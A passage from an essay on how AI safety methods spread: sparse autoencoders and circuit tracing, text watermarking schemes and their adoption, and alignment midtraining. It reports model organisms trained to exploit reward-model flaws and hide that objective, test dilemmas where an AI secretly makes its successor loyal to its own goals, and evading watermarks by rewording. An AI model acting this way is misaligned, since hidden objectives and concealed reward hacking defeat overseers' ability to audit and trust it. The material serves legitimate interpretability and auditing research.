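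Misuse is a more debatable reason for withholding code. The same training process can instil good rules or bad ones, and one of the 11 personas in *Open Character Training* is a saboteur that hides harmful suggestions in advice that seems helpful. Maiya and colleagues released it with the others, presumably so that researchers could study it. Withholding Anthropic's code would not have prevented anyone from training a similar persona, since DPO and suitable open models were already freely available. The misuse argument would be stronger for code that gave users an ability they could not easily get elsewhere, such as a developer's full system for training reasoning models.

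Companies may also learn from one another without publishing code. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the essay's author that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which may be easier for companies with offices near each other. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also have a formal agreement, signed in March 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The public description of the agreement doesn't appear to cover techniques for making models safer.

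## Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing: outside code first, the authors' code later

Anthropic and OpenAI announced their training methods first, and outsiders wrote code for them afterwards. With sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study what happens inside a model, outsiders were slightly ahead. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) appeared on 15 September with a link to the code for its experiments. Anthropic published a better-known paper on the same idea 19 days later, without training code. In 2025 Anthropic described a related method, circuit tracing, and released a library for it about two months later. Comparing outside use before and after that release gives a rough test of the packaging explanation.

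### What a sparse autoencoder does

Developers can see every number inside a model, but they mostly don't know what the numbers mean. Anthropic says this is one reason it is hard to certify that a model is safe. A model that behaves well in tests might do so for the wrong reasons, and Cunningham and colleagues mention that future systems might deceive people. If researchers could find the part of a model's activity that corresponds to deception, they might be able to monitor or suppress it.

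Neurons, the individual numbers in the middle of each MLP, are the obvious parts to examine, but many of them respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few concepts are active at a time; otherwise, the combinations would interfere with one another.

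A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that tries to recover these combinations. If x is a list of activations from one layer of the model, the version by Cunningham and colleagues computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

and its training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of the matrix M is a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a feature, and each entry of c measures how strongly one feature is present. Multiplying each feature by its entry in c and adding the results gives x̂, a reconstruction of x. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, α times the sum of the entries of c, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each x from only a few features. Every row of M has the same length, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by making the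 features longer and the entries of c smaller.

The features come without labels, so someone has to interpret them. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 read passages in which a feature was active, describe the feature, and use the description to predict where else it would be active. Each feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. In one layer of a small open model, the first five features scored between −0.11 and 0.57. One that scored 0.55 responded to the letter W and words beginning with it. On average, SAE features scored higher than the original activations or directions from other standard methods, but this advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last.

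Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether features influence what a model writes. They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which it should finish with "Bob". They recorded the features again with Vanessa in place of Bob, then copied some of the new values into the original run:

x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ.

Here fⱼ is the direction of feature j, and cⱼ and c̄ⱼ are its strengths in the Bob and Vanessa versions. Copying a few features changed the model's predictions as much as copying a larger number of components from principal component analysis, a standard way of splitting data into directions. This is better evidence than the descriptions alone, though it comes from one simple task in a small model.

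### How the code spread

In Anthropic's paper, Bricken and colleagues studied an even simpler model, with one layer and 512 neurons, but in much more detail. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion recorded activations, and concentrated on a set of 4,096 features. They published a public online browser for the features and an appendix of advice on training SAEs, but readers still had to write the training program or adapt somebody else's.

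Neel Nanda soon published *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, along with trained autoencoders, a tutorial notebook and training code that Nanda called "scrappy". Anthropic had reported that in very wide autoencoders, most features were hardly ever active and had no obvious meaning, so most of the capacity was wasted. Nanda found that the vectors used to detect these features all pointed in nearly the same direction. Anthropic's researchers took up this observation in a later note on their Transformer Circuits Thread.

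Other researchers released trained SAEs so that people didn't have to train their own. Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller released trained SAEs and their training program in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, reasoning that more people were starting projects that would need them. The reconstruction errors they first reported were much too high, and they later corrected them. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* added SAEs for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a model adds its output. Its author said that advice from Anthropic and others had made the training faster, so Anthropic's written advice helped outsiders even without a program.

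Ready-made SAEs for larger models followed. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models, and *Llama Scope* (2024) supplied 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1-8B. The library SAELens gave researchers a common way to train and load SAEs. These releases probably mattered more than the original code, since the loss function takes only a few lines to write but training a good SAE on a large model takes a lot of compute.

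Anthropic meanwhile continued to publish results and training tips as text. It applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model at the time. Hoagy Cunningham, the lead author of the outside paper, co-wrote a note on training techniques in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025).

Outsiders took about 14 months to rebuild Constitutional AI but only weeks to rebuild SAEs, even though Anthropic withheld the training code for both. SAEs were easier because they work on tiny models and don't need a capable assistant to generate training data. The code from Cunningham and colleagues may also have helped, but Nanda chose to replicate Anthropic's paper instead of theirs, which suggests that Anthropic's results or reputation attracted at least some of the early interest.

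### Circuit tracing before and after the library

An SAE can identify which features are active but not how one leads to another. In March 2025, Anthropic described attribution graphs, which are meant to show these connections. To make one, researchers first replace the model's MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

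For a given prompt, the researchers then hold the model's attention patterns fixed. This makes the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one easy to calculate:

contribution of feature i to feature j = aᵢwᵢⱼ.

aᵢ is the strength of feature i, and wᵢⱼ measures how closely its output matches what feature j responds to. If a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a graph might connect features for Dallas to features for Texas, and those to the answer "Austin". Complete graphs are enormous, so researchers remove the weak connections and group related features by hand.

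Circuit tracing is much more work to rebuild than an SAE, because it requires a set of transcoders for the whole model, a program to calculate and prune the graphs, and a way to view them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for this on 29 May. Participants in the company's fellowship programme led the project, with help from the group Decode Research. The library works with popular open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts a version that needs no installation.

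In the roughly nine weeks before the release, Anthropic's methods drew plenty of outside interest but little visible use. In an online discussion, for example, a Google DeepMind researcher praised Anthropic's methods for pruning graphs. Researchers could already trace circuits with SAE features using other methods, including one in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, so they had no urgent need to rebuild Anthropic's.

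After the release, other organisations began to add to the library. Neuronpedia lists cross-layer transcoders for two small open models and a training program from the research group EleutherAI for people with limited computing power. It also lists a video course on attribution graphs, hosted by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire. In 2026 the library gained support for transcoders trained by researchers at Meta, and Neuronpedia reported a community project that looked for recurring patterns in the graphs. Much of this work would have been of no use without a shared library.

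This supports the packaging explanation, but less strongly than the sequence of events might suggest. Nine weeks is a short time to rebuild a complicated method and publish results, so some of the later activity might have happened without the release. The release also combined code, trained transcoders and a website, and it is impossible to tell which mattered most. Neuronpedia helped build the tools and has an interest in showing that people use them, and it lists projects without counting users. Still, outsiders quickly rebuilt SAEs without Anthropic's code, whereas visible use of circuit tracing, which is more complicated, mostly followed the library. Packaging should make the most difference for techniques that are otherwise hard to apply.

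### Disappointing results on practical tasks

SAEs spread widely before anyone had good evidence that they were useful for practical work. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that SAEs lost a lot of information. Replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction typically made a language model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda agreed the loss was real but said it was difficult to convert to computing power, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

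In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a task that matters to developers, recognising harmful requests. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations. Researchers train it on labelled examples, so it may learn accidental patterns in them. The team thought a probe limited to a few SAE features might avoid this problem and do better on unfamiliar prompts.

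The activations came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks. Some of these prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the important words in a dangerous question.

Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe using the best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features handled familiar prompts well but was clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations than on the originals, so the SAE had apparently discarded information about harmful intent.

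SAEs did help Smith and colleagues discover that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before comparing the probes. They acknowledge that this slightly favoured ordinary probes, which might otherwise have learned to rely on the formatting.

The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority and said that the field had probably invested too much in it. They also based this decision on evidence from other studies. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) had tested SAE probes on 113 datasets and found no consistent benefit from adding them to standard methods. Simple methods were also about as good as SAEs at finding accidental patterns in data, the one use that had impressed the DeepMind team. Other studies had reported poor results when SAEs were used for unlearning and for steering,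 where they are an alternative to the steering vectors in EasyEdit2.

Marks, who had worked on a test of auditing methods at Anthropic, thought the probing experiment was a poor test of SAEs because even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes. Marks argued that a classifier that uses a few understandable concepts won't necessarily work better on new data. Another commenter objected that a linear probe learns the experimenters' definition of harm from labelled examples. An SAE might instead find the model's slightly different concept of harm, which would be less useful for classification but perhaps more useful for predicting what the model will do.

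These objections are reasonable, but they don't show that SAEs work well at anything else. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, finding tasks where they beat simpler methods should not be so hard. Marks partly agreed and had also become less optimistic about interpretability after finding that a simple search of the training data worked well in the auditing test. But Marks still saw a use for interpretability when developers can't collect examples that separate a good motive from a bad one. For instance, an honest model and a sycophantic one might give the same answers in every available test.

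*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that SAEs and several other interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. A convincing description of a feature is therefore weak evidence unless researchers compare it with what the same method finds in a random network.

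### The return to neurons

In 2026, several groups questioned whether researchers needed SAEs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through ordinary MLP neurons and found that the neurons gave explanations as sparse as those from SAE features.

In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of Goodfire, made a broader argument against superposition. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of these halves had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were still unexplained. In Anthropic's 2023 study, the typical neuron had scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models, and warns that the exact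 figures depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, examined how many neurons a model needs at a time. In one large model, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised the prediction loss by just 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models, with less encouraging results. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest, so explaining a single prediction may become harder as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to understand.

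Research from Anthropic's fellowship programme also favoured neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they tested neurons on practical tasks and found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

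Neurons are already part of every model, so using them requires no SAE training. This was also true in 2023, yet researchers trained SAEs because the evidence seemed to show that neurons were hard to interpret. Their choice favours the effectiveness explanation, although much of that evidence now looks weaker.

### Whether use fell

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved its research elsewhere in response to the evidence, much as the effectiveness explanation predicts. But the team kept SAEs for investigating unexpected behaviour, and many other researchers continued to use them. In 2026 SAELens added a benchmark with about 16,000 artificial features, which lets SAE developers check their results against a known answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026) uses SAEs to separate the information a probe can read from the information that affects a model's behaviour. In November,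 Shone and Dunlap still listed SAEs and transcoders among the main foundations of interpretability tools.

Researchers did not abandon SAEs after disappointing results on practical tasks, though use could have fallen, since none of this evidence measures how many people use them. One likely reason is that free software and ready-made SAEs make them easy to try. Another may be that the strongest negative results concerned classification, and a researcher who wants ideas about why a model behaves strangely may have other standards. An SAE that suggests ten explanations is useful to that researcher if all ten can be tested and one turns out to be right.

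### Audits and the auditing game

Developers could use these methods to look for hidden problems in a model before releasing it. In research published in March 2025, Anthropic tested how well such an audit might work by training a model to have a secret objective and asking four teams to investigate it. The model exploited flaws in a reward model and hid that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods developed during the exercise informed later audits of production models.

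This describes developer uptake without identifying the methods or how much they contributed. The tools used in the exercise included SAEs and the simple search of training data that Marks found effective. Google DeepMind considered ordinary linear probes a promising way to monitor advanced models with little compute, as its test results would suggest.

In December 2025, about nine months after the original study, Sheshadri and colleagues released an open version of the model with the secret objective, along with its training data. Their version is based on Llama 3.3 70B. They believed auditing research would progress faster if more such models were public. Without a public version, outsiders could not try their own methods on the model.

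Sheshadri and colleagues' replication used DPO in place of the original reinforcement learning, partly because reinforcement learning can require complicated systems that have little open-source support. They first trained the model on invented documents describing about 50 flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit those flaws, and finally trained it not to reveal this when questioned. The model also learned to exploit flaws that the second stage had left out, so it had learned something more general than a set of specific behaviors.

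Two techniques that had sometimes made Anthropic's model reveal its objective, including having it write the user's side of a conversation, almost never worked on the open version. An SAE that Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model was more promising. One of its features became active when the open version recommended films for no reason, used needless decimal places or exploited other flaws. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and technology, and to a lesser extent to text about machine learning. Since Sheshadri and colleagues did not repeat the exercise with human teams, they don't know whether an auditor who found this feature would have worked out what the model was hiding.

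## Text watermarking: one purpose, three forms of release

Text watermarking mostly benefits people other than the model's developer, such as teachers marking essays or readers of political comments online, whereas an audit that finds a hidden fault in a model benefits its developer directly. A watermark is a pattern in a model's choice of words that readers can't see but a suitable detector can recognise. Ordinary AI-detection software looks instead for words and phrases that models overuse. OpenAI withdrew a detector of that kind in 2023 because of its low accuracy, according to Information Age.

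Watermarking uses the randomness in how a model writes. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it picks one at random. When several words would do equally well, the software can use a secret key to choose among them without harming the text. This doesn't work where only one word will do, as after "2 + 2 =". Long passages of free prose are therefore the easiest to mark, while short answers, lists of facts and most computer code are difficult.

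### Aaronson's scheme: a talk and an interview

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, worked on watermarking while on leave at OpenAI. In his November 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he argued that most harmful uses of a text generator depend on hiding that the text was generated. A watermark could therefore make plagiarism, mass propaganda and impersonation all harder. OpenAI could instead have kept a database of everything its models wrote, but letting other people check text against it might have revealed what users had been doing.

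The talk came without a paper or code, and explained the method only for tokens that the model considers equally likely. Aaronson gave the general rule five months later, in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). A pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key, takes each candidate token together with the four tokens before it and returns a number r between 0 and 1. If the model gives candidate i the probability pᵢ, the software picks the candidate with the highest value of

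rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

Suppose the next word could be "grey", with a probability of 75 percent, or "overcast", with 25 percent, and their numbers are 0.6 and 0.8. The formula gives about 0.51 for "grey" and 0.41 for "overcast", so "grey" is chosen despite its lower number. "Overcast" would have needed a number above about 0.84. Over many different contexts, each word is chosen at a rate that exactly matches its probability, so the watermark doesn't make the writing worse.

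The detector doesn't know the prompt and so can't work out the probabilities, but anyone with the key can recalculate r for each token in the text. The score is

S = sum of log(1/(1 − r)) over all the tokens.

In unmarked text, each token adds 1 to the score on average. If the watermark has chosen between two equally likely words, the average is 1.5. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed for a reliable verdict grows in proportion to

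(1/H²) · log(1/α),

where H is the average entropy per token, a measure of how open the model's choices are, and α is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer. Halving the entropy quadruples the amount of text needed, whereas asking for greater certainty costs comparatively little.

Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype, which needed a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. Outsiders had to write their own versions. This took specialists little work, since the rule fits on one line. *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) uses it as a baseline under the name Gumbel-max. But when students on a 2025 course at UC San Diego had to implement the scheme for DNA sequences, only about half the groups got it right. A common mistake was to use the model's probabilities in the detection score, which working code from the inventor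 would probably have prevented.

### The green list: a paper with code

In January 2023, two months after Aaronson's talk, a group at the University of Maryland published a different scheme along with its code and a demonstration. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, use the previous token to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then favours green tokens by adding a constant, δ, to their logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. The new probability of token k is

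e^(lₖ + δgₖ) / sum of e^(lⱼ + δgⱼ) over all tokens j,

where l is a token's logit and g is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones. With δ at 2, an even choice between a green word and a red one becomes 88 to 12 in favour of green. If the red word had a probability of 99 percent, it would still win about 93 percent of the time. A simpler version banned red words altogether, which could prevent a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

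To detect the watermark, a program rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If G of the T tokens are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

For example, if half the vocabulary is green each time, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If the program finds 140, z is 40 divided by √50, or about 5.7. Unmarked text has roughly a 1 in 130 million chance of scoring at least that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which should give about three false alarms per 100,000 unmarked passages.

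They tested the scheme on about 500 passages of 200 tokens each from OPT-1.3B, a small open-weight model. The passages each contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4 percent of them. Most of the passages it missed had low entropy, typically because the model was reproducing memorised text.

The false-alarm rate is less certain than the formula suggests. A human writer who repeats a phrase also repeats its green tokens, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each phrase only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-score is imprecise and produces more false alarms than expected.

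### SynthID-Text: a product, then a paper with code

Google DeepMind developed the third scheme, SynthID-Text, and used it before releasing any code. It announced the method on 14 May in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) and applied it to text from the Gemini chatbot. In October, it published the paper in *Nature* and released the code. According to InfoQ (2026), the release works with Hugging Face's software, so developers can add the watermark to models they already run with it.

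Google's SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. Pseudorandom scores, which depend on a key and the preceding tokens, decide each match. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from late 2025, Aaronson called SynthID-Text extremely similar to the scheme proposed at OpenAI.

The live test was far larger than most experiments on safety techniques. Researchers analysed users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports no statistically significant difference in the ratings. In a separate controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

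These results are strong evidence that the watermark doesn't spoil a product, but they don't measure how reliably a detector finds it. They also can't show how customers would react to being told about the watermark, because the users rated only the answers.

The released code lets other developers watermark their own models' text and check for that watermark. A teacher can't use it to detect Gemini's watermark, because that requires Google's key. Aaronson complained that people had to apply to use Google's detector and that the company had been "stingy" about granting access. One reason to keep a key secret is that anyone who had it could write something offensive, add the watermark and blame the developer.

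### Researchers and developers choose differently

MarkLLM, an open-source watermarking toolkit, lets researchers run all three schemes through one interface, much as EasyEdit does for model editing. But researchers had already compared Aaronson's rule with the green list without a shared toolkit from either inventor.

The green list seems to be the more common starting point in research. *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* (2025) compares a new method with it on six sets of writing tasks, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* adapts it to a different kind of language model. This fits the packaging explanation, but a handful of papers is too few to establish a ranking. The green list also had a paper with proofs and test results, whereas anyone citing Aaronson's rule had to piece it together from a talk and a podcast. SynthID-Text appeared almost two years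 after the green list, so researchers have had less time to use it.

Developers have preferred Aaronson's approach to the green list. Anthropic now uses a version of SynthID-Text, one of a family of methods that it traces to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. Developers probably prefer these methods because they leave the model's probabilities alone, while the green list deliberately changes them. A company that sells prose has good reason to avoid making it even slightly worse, though a researcher can accept that in an experiment. Aaronson's idea, first released without code, has therefore had more influence on products than the green list, whose code anyone could download.

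### OpenAI's unused detector

OpenAI had the earliest of the three schemes but went years without putting a text watermark in ChatGPT. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had a tool to recognise its own text. According to BGR's account of the report, the tool had been ready for at least a year and was 99.9 percent accurate. OODA Loop's *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* repeats a remark from someone familiar with the project that releasing the tool was "just a matter of pressing a button".

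OpenAI confirmed on the day of the report, in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), that it had developed a highly accurate text watermark. It gave several reasons for not releasing it. A determined user can remove the watermark by having another program translate or reword the text, though Aaronson told Axios in *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) that most students who cheat put in little effort. OpenAI also worried about stigmatising people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Even a low rate of false alarms would produce many false alarms across a large volume of text. The company also considered images and audio a higher risk and was working on those first.

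Aaronson recalled in 2025 that OpenAI had feared people would hate the watermark and move to a competitor, though the company's statement did not mention losing customers. Willison (2024) quotes the *Journal*'s description of a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, in which people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But BGR reports another finding that may explain the company's fear: about a third of ChatGPT's users might stop using it if OpenAI introduced the measure. People don't always do what they tell a survey, but a company could hardly ignore that figure.

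Neither packaging nor effectiveness accounts for this well. OpenAI's own staff had built the tool, so it was easy to apply, and the company considered it accurate. Deployer incentives offer a third explanation: a developer may leave a working technique unused because its costs fall on the developer and its benefits go to others. The simple model of adoption, p × b > c, can include these incentives with two more terms:

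p × b + f > c + m.

Here b is what a working watermark is worth to the developer itself, m is the business it expects to lose by watermarking, and f is the penalty it expects for leaving text unmarked. If b is small and m is large, neither better evidence nor better packaging will make much difference. The loss m also depends on competitors, because customers who dislike watermarks can switch only if a competitor offers unmarked text.

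Incentives may not be the whole explanation, since some of OpenAI's stated doubts were about how well the watermark would work in practice. Google marked Gemini's text more than two years before the European Union required it, which shows that a company can accept the drawbacks of watermarking without being forced to. Those drawbacks may have been smaller for Google, because students and office workers had little to fear from the mark while few people could use its detector.

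### Marking duties in the EU and China

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make AI-generated text detectable by machine, except when the text is very short. AI World's *Anthropic starts watermarking Claude's output* (2026) reports that systems already on the market have until the end of the year to comply. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed a code of practice on how to meet the requirement.

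Anthropic announced its text watermark that month and said it was doing so to comply with the Act. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, notes that the company first disclosed the change in a help-centre update, as one might with a compliance measure, rather than in a product announcement. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models that support the watermark, including some released long before the deadline. Six of them may not mark text reliably if a user changes certain settings that control randomness. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic has no lasting way to limit it to one region. The company offers its detector to selected groups, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations.

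Here one developer clearly adopted another's published technique. But the code for SynthID-Text and the results of the Gemini test had been public for almost two years by then, and Anthropic says it acted because of the law. The code and the test may have influenced which watermark it chose. Anthropic also uses the test results to reassure customers that watermarking won't make their text worse.

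OpenAI followed on 5 October with a system called textGrain. It marks text from ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex for eligible users in the EU, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Customers who build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) can switch the watermark on anywhere in the world. The software works just as well outside Europe, so the law is the obvious reason that OpenAI marks text by default only in the EU.

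OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) supports some of that caution. At a setting meant to falsely flag 1 percent of unmarked passages, the detector catches about 80 percent of marked passages of 200 tokens. A university that checked 10,000 passages that students wrote themselves could expect about 100 false alarms at that setting. The 80 percent rate looks much worse than the 99.9 percent from 2024, but the two figures may refer to different methods or lengths of text. The green list did better at the same length, though on a small, older model and by changing the model's probabilities.

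OpenAI moved sooner and went further with images than with text. In May 2026, before the duty took effect, it adopted Google's SynthID watermark for images and offered the public a preview of a tool for checking them (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). It added audio in July. So OpenAI did not object to watermarks in general or to using a competitor's technology. The difference fits its earlier view that images and audio were riskier. People may also be less bothered by a watermark on a picture than by one on their essay or work email.

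After Anthropic's announcement, some customers reacted as OpenAI had feared. Information Age describes reports of people cancelling their subscriptions, including a software engineer outside the EU who objected to marking work produced with a paid account. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) calls any loss of clarity or quality for the sake of a hidden mark unacceptable. These anecdotes don't show how many customers left. The law also requires competitors to mark their text, which should limit how many customers leave, though they can still switch to models without watermarks.

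China's labelling rules took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025, but are less likely to have spread these three schemes because they only encourage developers to use digital watermarks. They require visible labels on some AI-generated content and hidden labels in file metadata, so a developer can comply without changing how its model chooses words.

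## Alignment midtraining: an outside group's published data tested by OpenAI

A small nonprofit group studied alignment midtraining on modest models and put its training data online in December 2025. About three months later, OpenAI published a test of that data on a much more capable model. No law led OpenAI to try the method, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI began watermarking text when European law required it.

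Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. In midtraining, it continues learning this way from a smaller collection that the developer has chosen for its quality or for a special purpose. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations and reinforcement learning.

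Alignment midtraining adds documents about AI systems that behave well, such as invented news articles, research papers and stories, to a model's training data. These documents are meant to change the model's predictions of how an AI will behave, whereas deliberative alignment uses worked answers to teach a model its rules. The method also differs from filtering, which removes hazardous material before training.

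The idea came from a worry that researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. The internet is full of descriptions of AI systems that lie or seize power, both in science fiction and in safety research. A model trained on these descriptions might learn that AI systems behave this way, then do the same when told it is an AI assistant. If so, descriptions of AI systems behaving well should have the opposite effect.

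### The original study

To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each. They trained each model on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

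The team measured behaviour with 4,174 questions that each offered a good action and a bad one. In one question, a model designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts and the rest from a textbook on AI safety. For each question in the first group, other models wrote thousands of documents describing AI systems in similar situations. The team generated no documents for the textbook questions, so it could use them to test whether the effect extended beyond the situations in the training data.

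| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Before post-training, good examples helped much more than removing discussion of AI did, while bad examples did only slight harm. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with about 2 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action for 34 percent of the article questions, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on good examples.

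The model trained on examples of bad behaviour ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary text. This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which models copy whatever they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

The timing of the good examples made only a small difference. With the documents spread throughout training, the post-trained model chose badly 13.2 percent of the time. When the team added them only in a short extra stage at the end, using about a tenth as many, the figure was 15.2 percent. A developer can therefore try the method with much less training by applying it to an existing model. The documents also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability from 49 percent to between 45 and 47 percent.

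The evidence was promising but narrow. The training documents closely matched the test questions, and even the textbook questions used the same format and covered the same kinds of dilemma. Training on general stories about friendly AI characters worked much less well. The models were also too small for realistic tests involving tool use and long tasks, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning.

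Tice and colleagues released:

- the trained models, which differ only in their AI-related training text;
- about 11 billion tokens of invented documents, showing both good and bad behaviour;
- the filtered training text;
- the 4,174 test questions.

None of this is a training program, so the study counts as a partial release. The team had put an earlier set of about 559,000 documents on Hugging Face with the first version of *Alignment Pretraining*, which also recommended that developers start alignment work during pretraining. The team says the dataset OpenAI later used took about three days to make.

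### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes three versions of a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's small reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, one version trained on 230,000 of the documents about good behaviour (about 340 million tokens), a second trained on the same number of documents about bad behaviour, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning problems. OpenAI left out safety training so it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

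| Type of test | Good examples compared with bad | Either kind compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Good examples gave better behaviour | Good examples helped; bad examples hurt |
| Chat (seven tests) | Similar on five tests; each did better on one | As good or better on all seven |
| Agentic | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

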